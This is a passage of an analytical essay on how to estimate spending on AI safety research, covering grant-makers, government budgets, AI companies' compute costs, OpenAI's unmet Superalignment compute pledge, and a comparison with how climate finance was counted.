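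The relevant programme is AI resilience, led by OpenAI co-founder Zaremba. When he wrote, the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for work on biological threats, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and model safety. The foundation describes model safety as independent testing, industry standards and foundational research. Zaremba doesn't say how much goes to each area. An even split would give model safety about $33 million, so the $250 million in the table could be several times too high under a narrow definition.

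### Public budgets

Governments publish their budgets, but the bodies they fund often do several jobs. The figures below are budget allocations, except the European one, which is the value of a contract put out to tender. Accounts of what governments spent usually appear much later.

| Body or programme | Published figure | Rough yearly value, $ millions | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | 88 | Testing, research and advice |
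| Safeguarded AI, UK | £59 million over several years | 20 | Research |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million in 2024, under its earlier name | 10 | Testing and standards |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | 7 | Research and testing |
| EU AI Office, safety contract | About €9 million over several years | 3 | Testing for enforcement |

Together these come to nearly $130 million a year, roughly a third of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. Only part of this money funds research. Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is almost all research. The American centre mainly tests models and develops voluntary standards. The EU AI Office enforces the bloc's AI law, and most of its staff would not count as safety researchers under any of the usual definitions. The British institute does a good deal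 of research, but its headline budget doesn't separate this from testing and administration.

The institute's Alignment Project is easier to classify because it only gives grants for research. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to about £27 million by February 2026, but some of that is private money. OpenAI agreed to give $7.5 million in a grant administered by the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy (Business Today, 2026). OpenAI explained that the project already had a grant-making pipeline and a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals.

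The US National Science Foundation also used a mix of public and private money when it announced $20 million for research on safe learning systems over 2023 and 2024, of which Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million. A table of public spending should therefore list $15 million, provided that Open Philanthropy's contribution appears among the private grants.

### Counting the same dollar twice

The risk of double counting is greatest when one grant-maker funds another. In June 2024 Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI $12 million to hand out to other researchers, according to a copy of the database entry in Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting*. Someone who added both organisations' grants would count it as $24 million. About 40 percent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 also came from Open Philanthropy, and the overview for that year subtracted it. Lightcone Commons is starting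 with money from the main donors behind Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so its $20 million for 2026 may already be in other rows of the table.

Including recipients' announcements also leads to double counting. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments made during 2025 and names five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the industry-backed AI Safety Fund. Three of the five are already in the table of funders above. Adding FAR.AI's $30 million to that table would count most of the money twice.

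Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* shows that Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $28,675,000 for FAR.AI in September 2025. The dates suggest that the announced total includes this grant. If so, the other supporters gave little by comparison. Any contribution from the AI Safety Fund may appear a third time, in the accounts of the companies that pay into the fund.

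To avoid these problems, anyone adding up the spending has to count all of it at the same point in the chain. Counting money when it leaves the original donor works well for comparing funders. Counting it when the final recipient spends it gives a better picture of research, but fewer organisations publish the necessary figures.

### Three years of money in one

FAR.AI's large grant also covers three years. Recording it all in 2025 adds $28.7 million to that year's total, whereas spreading it evenly would add about $9.6 million a year.

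Coefficient Giving's grants in 2026 raise the same issue on a larger scale. It recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a non-profit lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field. Counting both grants in full in one year adds about $138 million to that year's total, while spreading them evenly over their terms adds about $58 million. The figure for Redwood's grant in Stan's headline is $36 million, which is about half of Coefficient Giving's figure and may be one year's share.

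Some funders have good reason to report commitments. A promise of three years' salary lets a lab hire people it otherwise couldn't, and the commitment figure shows how much a funder decided to give that year. But when commitments double or triple every year, they far exceed what recipients spend in the same year. Suppose recipients spend half of each Coefficient Giving grant in the year of the award and half in the next. Spending in 2025 would then be about $260 million, not $351 million. In 2026 it would be about $675 million even if commitments reached $1 billion. When giving slows, commitments can understate spending, because labs are still spending earlier grants.

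### Sorting whole organisations

Grant databases usually record who received the money but only roughly what they did with it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended about $34.2 million for 89 organisations in 2025. An outside analyst read their websites and assigned each organisation one or two causes. The minimum estimate for a cause includes only grants to organisations that clearly work mainly on it. The maximum also includes, in full, the grants to every other organisation that has it as one of two causes.

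| Cause | Minimum, $ millions | Maximum, $ millions | Average, $ millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 28.2 | 30.6 | 29.4 |
| Biological risks | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Other global catastrophic risks | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Various | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.1 |

The maximums add up to $36.7 million, more than the fund gave, because they count grants to organisations with two causes twice. The averages add up to the right total because they in effect split each of those organisations' grants equally between its two causes. Only about $2.5 million was in doubt, so the choice of attribution rule changes this fund's AI total very little.

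The larger uncertainty is about what the AI category includes. Tallinn's priorities include liability laws, speed limits for AI development and ways to switch systems off, and groups that campaign for these are not doing experimental or theoretical safety research. For organisations that work only partly on safety, CEA estimated what proportion of their projects were relevant. That takes longer, but it is the only way to separate a lab's spending on research from its spending on conferences. FAR.AI, for instance, planned to use its new money for a policy team, fellowships and events as well as more researchers.

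### Research that appears in no safety database

The errors so far mostly make totals too high. Missing academic research makes them too low, because a professor may study the robustness of AI systems on an ordinary computer science grant that nobody labels as safety. CEA left such work out because it couldn't judge the relevance or find the budgets. The 2023 overview does estimate it, with a lower bound of $220,000 a year and an upper bound of $64 million. The lower bound covers only academics who saw themselves as part of the safety community.

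British doctoral training shows why the bounds are so far apart. In 2022 Britain's main research funder announced £117 million for AI training centres, enough for at least 500 students. The priorities included responsible and trustworthy AI, but also health, agriculture, defence and the creative industries. Counting the whole sum would have added more than the AI Security Institute's yearly budget, but leaving it out would have missed students whose work plainly fits even the middle definition. A fair estimate would require reading the project descriptions.

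### A range for 2025 and 2026

The high figure below includes commitments and public budgets in full and uses the wider count for Coefficient Giving. The low figure spreads Coefficient Giving's grants over two years and counts half of all private money as research, the share CEA found for 2017 when companies are excluded. It also includes only a third of the British institute's budget, the share assumed to go to research.

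| Step | 2025, $ millions |
|---|---|
| Private commitments at face value | 550 |
| Public budgets in full | 130 |
| **High figure** | **680** |
| Private money, with the largest funder's grants spread over two years | 410 |
| Half of that money, for research | 205 |
| Research share of public budgets | 60 |
| **Low figure** | **265** |

Both figures leave out companies' own spending and academic work funded by general grants. They may still count some money twice, because Longview and others don't say whose donations they directed. The weakest part of the low figure is the assumption that half of the private money pays for research. If the share were two-thirds, the low figure would be about $330 million.

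In 2025, foundations and governments paid for roughly $265 million of technical safety research, broadly using the middle definition. They committed about $680 million if the total also includes policy, advocacy, training, testing and administration. The same method gives about $470 million to $1.9 billion for 2026. The lower estimate assumes that every funder except Coefficient Giving stays at its 2025 level, and the upper estimate assumes that every funder carries out its plans.

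## Estimating what AI companies spend from the outside

AI companies may well spend more on safety research than all the foundations and governments above combined. Outsiders have to estimate the dollar amount from what a company publishes, how many people it employs, how much compute it buys, or what it tells investors.

### Counting publications

The publications on a company's research page are the easiest of these to count. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. A Google Gemini model estimated from each title the probability that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to yes or no, then fitted a curve for each company to estimate how the chance that a publication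 was about safety changed over time.

OpenAI's safety share was rising, DeepMind's was rising slightly, and Anthropic's was falling steadily. This surprised Finke, whose friends generally ranked Anthropic first for safety. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation mostly dates from 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it equal to OpenAI.

The data are thin for that conclusion. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so reclassifying one post moves a year's share by 17 percentage points. If three of six posts concern safety, a 90 percent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 85 percent. Fitting one curve across all the years helps, but Finke still found that the companies' intervals overlapped or nearly did. The rounding is also an all-or-nothing attribution rule, so a post that the model rates 51 percent likely to be about safety counts in full, while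 one rated 49 percent doesn't count.

Readers found two larger problems. One reader pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment site, which Finke's program had apparently missed. If the company had been moving safety posts to that site, the omission could account for some of Anthropic's decline. Finke agreed to add the site in a second version and published the model's classifications.

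The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that leading companies rarely publish research that would help a rival build a better model, but publish safety research and scientific applications more freely. DeepMind does a lot of science, so its safety share looks low for reasons unrelated to its language models. The reader who raised this objection thought that the important quantity was safety's share of work on frontier language models, and that it couldn't be worked out from public data. Finke had expected companies to publish successful capability results after about six months, but the reader replied that most are never published.

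Selective publication can badly distort estimates of safety's share of a company's research. Suppose a company runs 100 projects, ten of them on safety, and publishes eight of the safety projects and twelve of the others. Safety makes up 40 percent of its publications but only 10 percent of its projects. If the company then publishes only six of the other projects instead of twelve, safety's share of its publications rises to 57 percent, even though the research hasn't changed.

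Counts of the whole academic literature suffer less from commercial secrecy. Bengio and colleagues used an estimate of this kind, which put safety research at 1 to 3 percent of AI publications. But it mostly covers universities, and it counts a short theoretical paper the same as a study that used thousands of chips. Finke's count has the same weakness, which Finke called the biggest fault of the analysis. Finke suggested that a better version would use preprints and weight them by number of authors.

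### From people to dollars

Weighting papers by their number of authors gives a rough headcount, which is closer to a budget than a count of papers is. Outsiders can also estimate headcount from job titles, team pages and remarks by staff, though these figures go out of date within months because the companies grow so fast. Any headcount also depends on how safety work is defined, since one company may put the people who train models on human feedback in its safety team while another puts them in its product team.

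The next step is to estimate what each person costs. CEA's flat $300,000 per company researcher was sensible in 2017, when salary was most of a researcher's cost. But a company with 1,000 research staff and $4.1 billion of research compute, about what Anthropic had in 2025, would spend an average of $4.1 million on compute for each researcher. If each researcher cost $1 million to employ, compute would cost four times as much as employing them. A hundred safety researchers would then cost $100 million to employ, plus $410 million if they got an average share of the compute. They might get far less, as OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly did.

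Headcount is also becoming a worse guide to how much work gets done. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to 凤凰网. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Twenty researchers who direct thousands of agents may do more than a hundred who don't. Outsiders can't tell whether safety teams use agents more or less than other teams at the same company.

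Anthropic could probably work out how much of its work goes to safety. It has already drawn about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records and grouped them under 542 headings of varying detail. If someone also labeled each task as safety, capability or mixed, the company could compare safety's share of the work with its share of the staff.

### How the companies divide their compute

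Estimates of compute spending come closer to measuring the largest cost. Gan collects several by Epoch AI, which estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024, mostly into experiments, and about half in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's share in 2025 was about 60 percent.

Epoch AI had to infer much of its estimate for Anthropic. It began with a December 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion for the year and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, which implies total expenses of about $9.7 billion. The same report put spending on training models at $4.1 billion, and Epoch assumed this was all research compute. The report also gave a gross margin of 40 percent, so the direct costs of serving customers were 60 percent of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Epoch treated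 those costs as compute too. On these assumptions, research took $4.1 billion of the $6.8 billion spent on compute, or 60 percent, and $2.9 billion remained for pay and everything else.

Each step could be slightly wrong. Serving customers involves some costs besides chips, so $2.7 billion is probably a little high. What a reporter calls "training" may or may not include a safety team's experiments. The basic figures were late projections, not final accounts, though Epoch expected them to be close.

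AI companies are also hard to compare because they account differently for sales through partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own clouds. Anthropic books all the revenue from these sales and pays for the compute, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, booked only 20 percent of the revenue and didn't pay for the compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* follows each company's own treatment. If a company uses 50 units of compute for research, 30 for its own customers and 20 for customers who come through a partner, research takes 50 percent of the total under Anthropic's treatment but 62.5 percent under OpenAI's, which leaves out the partner's 20 units. Safety research's share of total compute would also rise by a quarter.

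None of these estimates separates safety from other research. The only figure here that does is the 6 percent Anthropic published for one week in July, and Gan notes that it depends on best-effort labels. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research took about 12 percent of research compute in the same week. The two categories presumably overlap, since AI agents can do safety research too.

### What Anthropic's filing adds

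On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company must submit before selling shares to the public. This version is preliminary, and the company may still amend it. Investors, suppliers and regulators will read it closely, and misstatements carry legal risk, so its financial figures deserve more trust than leaked projections.

The filing is less helpful on what the compute is used for. In passages that Gan quotes, the company describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" shared by researchers, customers and its own staff, and says it plans and assesses this pool "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". A company that manages its chips this way has no ready-made figure for safety compute. Gan uses the filing for the customers' share of compute but has to take the safety share from the September post.

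Gan calculates from the financial statements that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62 and 73 percent in those periods, went to research, model development, internal use and people who use Claude for free. Anthropic does not report these percentages directly.

The 2025 limit agrees well with other evidence. Epoch's estimate implies that customers accounted for about 40 percent, just above Gan's ceiling, as expected if some of the $2.7 billion wasn't compute. The totals also fit with figures from Sacra, an investment research firm, which put Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $4.381 billion in the first nine months of 2025. If the full year came to $6.8 billion, the last quarter came to about $2.4 billion, which is plausible given $1.39 billion in the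 second quarter of 2025 and roughly $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

The 27 percent is less certain. Compute expense for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion according to Sacra's figures, so paying customers would have used no more than $2.4 billion of it. Revenue in the second quarter alone was about $11.6 billion, so compute for paying customers would have cost at most 21 cents per dollar of revenue, a steep fall from the 60 cents in Epoch's estimate for 2025. This is possible if sales were growing much faster than the supply of chips, and Anthropic does report that demand has exceeded its capacity.

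If the limit is right, a dollar of compute that served paying customers brought in nearly $5 or more. When customers are waiting for capacity, a company that uses that compute for safety research could lose much more in sales than the dollar it records as spending. The loss on an extra unit of compute would be smaller than this average, because the customers willing to pay the most have probably already bought. Even so, a safety budget in dollars doesn't measure what a company gave up to do the research.

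A company may also describe safety differently to investors. Safety is a cost in a prospectus, so the company has less of its usual incentive to define safety spending broadly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger from AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is one commentator's reading, but it suggests that a prospectus might understate safety spending.

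Headlines about the filing mostly concerned much larger sums. Forlini (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to spend up to $567 billion on compute, while Mowshowitz put its total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Neither figure is a suitable baseline for a year's safety spending, since the company's compute expense in the first nine months of 2026 was $18.8 billion. Some commitments can also end early. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity under an agreement that runs to May 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

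Cape Fear Advisors found that other organisations named Anthropic in 999 filings between January and mid-July 2026. Outsiders can use such records to check much of what the company buys, but a supplier's contract for chips doesn't show whether the customer used them to search a model for hidden goals or to train the next one.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors reports revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. The net loss was about $40 billion larger, at $60.4 billion, mainly because OpenAI revalued financial instruments that investors held. That revaluation was not spending, so it should be excluded when calculating safety's share of spending.

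The reported figures don't list safety separately, but they can be used to estimate what 1% of research compute cost. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft. If all of that money, about $17 billion, was for compute, and Epoch is right that half of OpenAI's compute was for research, then each 1% of research compute cost about $85 million. OpenAI could have spent $85 million or $850 million on safety compute, and these totals wouldn't show the difference.

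Google and Meta are listed companies and publish audited figures for research and development spending, but these cover the whole group, including phones, headsets and advertising systems as well as frontier AI. Outsiders can't pick out the cost of a safety team at Google DeepMind from such a total. Compute is no easier to separate, because the AI labs share their parent companies' data centres. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. For Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta, it said only that these four and OpenAI together probably used less than half.

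### A range for one company

Anthropic in 2025 is the best case for a calculation because two sets of figures for its compute roughly agree. If research compute (C) is $4.1 billion and research pay (W) is $1 billion, research spending comes to $5.1 billion. The pay figure is a guess based on the earlier example of 1,000 staff at $1 million each. It is about a third of the $2.9 billion left after compute in Epoch's breakdown.

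Two more quantities are needed. Let f be the share of research staff who work on safety, and let q be the compute that each of them uses relative to a colleague in capability research. If q is 0.25, a safety researcher uses a quarter as much. Then

Safety spending = fW + C × fq / (fq + 1 − f)

The first term is the pay of safety staff, and the fraction in the second term is their share of all research compute. The table shows results in millions of dollars for assumed ranges of f, from 5 to 15 percent, and q, from 0.05 to 1.

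| Safety's share of research staff | Each uses 5% as much compute as a colleague | 25% as much | The same amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61 | 103 | 255 |
| 10% | 123 | 211 | 510 |
| 15% | 186 | 323 | 765 |

The results range from 1.2 to 15 percent of research spending, a more than twelvefold difference. Compute per researcher contributes most to the spread. Varying it changes the result fourfold across the row where safety staff are fixed at 10 percent, while varying the staff share changes the result threefold down each column. An outsider could narrow the range for the staff share somewhat by going through author lists and team pages, but no similar research would reveal how many chips each team gets. The guess about pay matters less, because doubling it to $2 billion would add between $50 million and $150 million.

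Anthropic's own figure of 6 percent removes much of this uncertainty. If safety took the same share of research compute in 2025 as in that week of July 2026, safety compute cost $246 million. Adding the pay of 5 to 15 percent of research staff gives a total of roughly $300 million to $400 million. The high end is now about a third above the low end, rather than twelve times as large. This estimate assumes that a single week in 2026 is representative of 2025, and it relies on Anthropic's definition of safety.

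If safety researchers each used as much compute as their colleagues, a 6 percent share of compute would mean they made up 6 percent of the research staff. But Anthropic cautions that safety work usually needs much less compute, which suggests they make up a larger share. If they each used a quarter as much, they would make up about 20 percent of the staff, which is higher than any share in the table and would bring the total to nearly $450 million.

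Even $300 million would exceed the low estimate of $265 million for technical safety research funded by all foundations and governments in 2025. Anthropic's spending has grown quickly since then, and its compute expense reached $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra. If 73 percent of that was research and 6 percent of the research was safety, safety compute cost about $430 million in three months. That estimate would be too high if much of the 73 percent went to serving free users. Higher prices also account for some of the growth, since Anthropic attributed lower margins that quarter mainly to $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute.

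### Asking the companies

Because even one figure from inside a company is so useful, the obvious alternative to estimating is to ask companies directly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, sends companies a questionnaire for its AI Safety Index, which grades their safety practices. Finke thought the index was a much better version of the publication count.

One strength of this approach is that readers can follow up some answers by checking whether a policy is online. The Future of Life Institute (2025) obtained answers of this sort from Anthropic for its winter edition. Its questionnaire has a detailed part on whistleblowing, which asks for the web address of any public policy. Elsewhere in its answers, Anthropic directed readers to the account of post-deployment monitoring on its transparency site and said it expected to publish more soon.

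A good question about money would be harder to write, because each company could choose what to count. Asking what share of research compute went to safety over a full year would be better than asking for a total, as long as the questionnaire also defined safety research and specified how to count work that serves both safety and other goals.

Companies also choose how they report on safety. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to repeat every year, is organised around progress towards five goals, the first of which is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". Progress arguably matters more than spending, but readers can't estimate a budget from it.

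## How a promised share depends on what it is a share of

A company can also promise a share for safety in advance. OpenAI did so on 5 July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead it. OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

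### What OpenAI promised

"Secured to date" limits the promise to a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, excluding anything it bought later. People soon dropped the qualifier. A South China Morning Post headline said the mission would use a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. Leike himself wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). Nearly three years later, Tech Brew still described the pledge as a fifth of the company's computing power.

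Even the full wording is ambiguous. "Secured" could mean only chips already running, or it could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. It is also unclear whether the compute was only for the team. OpenAI announced the two in the same sentence, but later in the announcement it promised the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected "many teams to contribute", so chips used by other teams could count.

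It is also unclear how much of the 20 percent was new. OpenAI said the team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer. But most of the previous alignment team joined Superalignment, as Leike said at the time, and they presumably already had some compute. It is similarly unclear how much climate aid is new when donors promise "new and additional" money without naming a baseline.

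### What the team got

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Four days after Leike resigned, the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount.

Kahn relied on six people familiar with the team's work, who stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their equity in the company, or both. They said that the team got its chips through the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and that its share of compute was far below 20 percent. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned this team down. Five said the team's trouble getting compute grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief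 executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned. The sixth said the team had had this trouble from the start.

Leike had said publicly, "Sometimes we were struggling for compute", but he gave no figure. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike in public, thanking him and describing an approach built mainly on testing models under development. Such testing counts as safety research under most definitions, but OpenAI had promised the compute for a different problem.

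Four unnamed people who had worked on the team or closely with it told the New Yorker that it actually had between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. The article, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, appeared in April 2026 and is quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. An unnamed researcher added that most of this compute was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

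An OpenAI employee who works on alignment and posts as "roon" responded to the article on social media, saying that the company still has an alignment team and that it is among OpenAI's largest and "most compute rich" research programmes. This is one employee's description of 2026 and gives no figures, so it doesn't contradict what the others said about 2023 and 2024. Mowshowitz accepted that OpenAI does a lot of alignment work but thought most of it concerned current or near-future models.

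The two articles agree, although they may share some sources. Murati's reported remark is arguably stronger evidence than the percentages, because an executive who thought the company was keeping its promise under a different way of counting would have had good reason to explain it.

### Did OpenAI drop safety from its tax filings?

Critics often mention the broken promise alongside a change in OpenAI's US tax filings. According to thezvi, OpenAI no longer lists safety under its "most significant activities". Fortune (2026) reported that the company had removed all safety language from its mission statement.

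Both refer to one box on the annual return that American non-profits file, which asks for the organisation's "mission or most significant activities". OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, filed by the non-profit that controls the company, mentions AI that "safely benefits humanity" and deploying "safe AI technology". OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 shortens the answer to a single sentence about ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so "safe" and "safely" did disappear from that box. But OpenAI had always used the box to state a mission and had never listed its activities there, so the change did not remove any activity.

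The next page of the 2024 return lists OpenAI's activities, several of which concern safety. They include grants for alignment and safety research, a new Safety and Security Committee, a method for training models to reason about written safety rules, and two papers on attacking its own models to find weaknesses. Fortune also exaggerated in reporting that "safely" had been in every earlier filing. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the answers from 2016 to 2024 and found that OpenAI added "safely" only in 2022, though it had mentioned safe AI in some form since 2016.

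The box is of little use for measuring spending either way. The return covers only the non-profit, which had one employee and spent $7.8 million in 2024, so it leaves out the company's spending on chips. The non-profit's grants nearly tripled that year, from $2.6 million to $7.6 million, just as its mission statement stopped mentioning safety. OpenAI didn't say how much of the grant money went to safety research.

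### One pledge, three budgets

The table shows what the safety work would get each year under three readings of "20 percent", assuming that OpenAI's compute is 100 units in the year of the pledge and triples every year.

| | Year of pledge | 1 year later | 2 years later | 3 years later | Units over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute, in units | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
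| 20% of each year's total | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
| 20 units spread over four years | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.19% | 20 |

The most generous reading of the promise gives forty times as much compute as the least generous. Tripling is only an assumption, but the share would also shrink with slower growth. If compute doubled each year, 5 units would fall from 5 percent of the total to about 0.6 percent in three years.

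OpenAI's wording could support either of the fixed amounts, but it doesn't really support 20 percent of a growing total, which is what most of the headlines implied. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody ever told the team how to calculate the figure. It might have been 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with the bulk in the fourth.

That last possibility lets a growing company delay most of the promised compute until it is a small share of the company's total. If the company delivers 1 unit in each of the first three years and the remaining 17 in the fourth, it can supply all 20 units without ever giving safety more than 1 percent of the compute it has at the time. The four years run until July 2027, so on this reading OpenAI could still keep the promise, although it closed the team that was supposed to lead the work.

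The reported 1 to 2 percent is hard to interpret because the New Yorker passage doesn't specify whether it is a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023 or of what it had later. If it refers to July 2023, the team was getting 1 to 2 units a year, well short of the 5 that an even spread requires. If it refers to the compute OpenAI had when the team closed, and compute tripled smoothly over the year, the total would have been about 250 units. One to 2 percent of that is 2.5 to 5 units a year, so only the top of the range would reach the required 5.

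A rough calculation in dollars gives a similar result. Farrow and Marantz valued the promised compute at potentially more than $1 billion. Spread evenly over four years, $1 billion is $250 million a year, or about 1.5 percent of the roughly $17 billion that OpenAI may have spent on compute in 2025. A company could therefore keep its pledge in full and still report a safety share low enough to seem scandalous.

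So the reported percentage alone can't settle whether OpenAI broke its promise, but the other evidence makes it likely that it did, at least as the team understood the promise. If OpenAI had been saving most of the compute for the fourth year, it would have had little reason to refuse its researchers' requests for compute without telling them why, and it would hardly have disbanded the team in the first year.

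### What a testable pledge has to fix

A pledge needs a base that outsiders can identify, either compute on a stated date or compute in each future year. A company may have good reason to pledge a fixed amount. It can't be sure what it will own in three years, and a team of 25 might struggle to use 540 units when the whole company had 100 at the start. A company that pledges a fixed amount should state the amount and leave out the percentage, because people will keep applying the percentage to the current total. Compute floors avoid this problem by using the current total, while some research tax reliefs use last year's spending as the base and reward only the increase.

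The unit also matters, because old chips are slower. Suppose a company has 100 chips and gives its safety team 2 old ones, and each of the other 98 does three times as much work as an old one. The team has 2 percent of the chips but only about 0.7 percent of the computing power.

In August 2026 OpenAI published another 20 percent figure, with a different base. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a new monitoring system for OpenAI's riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers. If the system covered a tenth of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would take about 2 percent of the new total. Even if it covered everything, monitoring would take 20 parts in 120, or a sixth. The figure will probably be misquoted as the share of its compute that OpenAI spends on safety.

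Because compute grows so fast, a promise with only an end date becomes easier to keep the longer a company delays. A minimum for each year would prevent such a delay. A minimum for each quarter would also fit the way OpenAI already sets its budgets, and would have let the Superalignment team show a shortfall by the autumn of 2023.

Companies can clearly track allocation at this level. In September 2026 OpenAI published changes in how it divides its chips between classes of model, according to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026). The allocation to the class that includes Astra, its most advanced at the time, fell 59.2 percent, and the allocation to the others rose 17.2 percent. Without a starting point, these changes don't reveal what share each class received. If the total stayed the same, Astra-class models went from about 22 percent of the chips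 to 9 percent. If the total grew, both shares would be lower.

A company can promise compute to a team or to a problem. A promise to a team is easy to check, but it needs to name a successor in case the company dissolves the team. A promise to a problem survives a reorganisation, but somebody has to decide which projects count. OpenAI's stated goal for Superalignment was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes building an automated AI researcher to advance both deep learning and alignment, and points out that such a system could also do safety research. Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI could argue that part of the compute used to build this system counts towards the pledge, even though the system would speed up capability research too. A pledge to a problem therefore needs a rule for how much of such mixed work to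 count.

A new team can't always use its full share at once, because it has to hire people and design experiments first. If it uses 2 of the 5 units due in a year, the other 3 might lapse, carry over or go to another safety team. If they lapse, managers have a reason to approve requests slowly. If they carry over, a fair rule would preserve the percentage rather than the number of units, because 3 units are 3 percent of the company's compute in the year of the pledge but 0.1 percent three years later. The company should also count compute toward the pledge only when the recipient has used it. Otherwise it could count chips set aside for safety even if it refused the team's requests and lent the chips to a product team.

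OpenAI could have specified all of this in a few lines. For example, it could have promised the Superalignment team, or whichever team took over its work, 5 percent of the operations that OpenAI's chips could perform as of July 2023, in each of the next four years. Any part the team did not use within a year would go to safety researchers outside the company. This promise uses the least generous of the three readings and sounds far less impressive than "20 percent", but the team would have known by July 2024 whether OpenAI was keeping it.

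## How climate finance came to be overstated

Governments faced the problem of an undefined base long before OpenAI did. At the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in 2009, rich countries promised that by 2020 they would together mobilise $100 billion a year to help developing countries deal with climate change. The money could come from aid budgets, development banks, or private investment that public money had attracted. Part would pay for limiting greenhouse gas emissions (mitigation) and part for preparing for floods, droughts and other effects of a warmer climate (adaptation). In Paris in 2015, governments extended the goal to 2025.

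On paper, rich countries met the $100 billion goal in 2022, two years late. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has tracked the goal since 2015 at their request. It estimates that climate finance rose from $52 billion in 2013 to $83.3 billion in 2020 and $115.9 billion in 2022. Climate Action Network's *OECD Climate Finance report* (2026) gives the latest estimates as $132.8 billion for 2023 and $136.7 billion for 2024. But governments have never agreed on what climate finance is. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* (2024), a review by a group that analyses aid data, points out that the $100 billion was a political compromise with no technical basis, so it put no limit on what donors could count. Most donors based their figures on an OECD scoring system designed for another purpose.

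### Scores that donors give themselves

The Rio markers are named after the three "Rio conventions", the UN agreements on climate change, biodiversity and desertification linked to the 1992 summit in Rio de Janeiro. The OECD's aid committee developed the markers in the late 1990s to track how far donors considered these subjects in ordinary aid. The original climate marker mainly covered mitigation, and the committee added a separate one for adaptation in 2009, the year of the Copenhagen promise.

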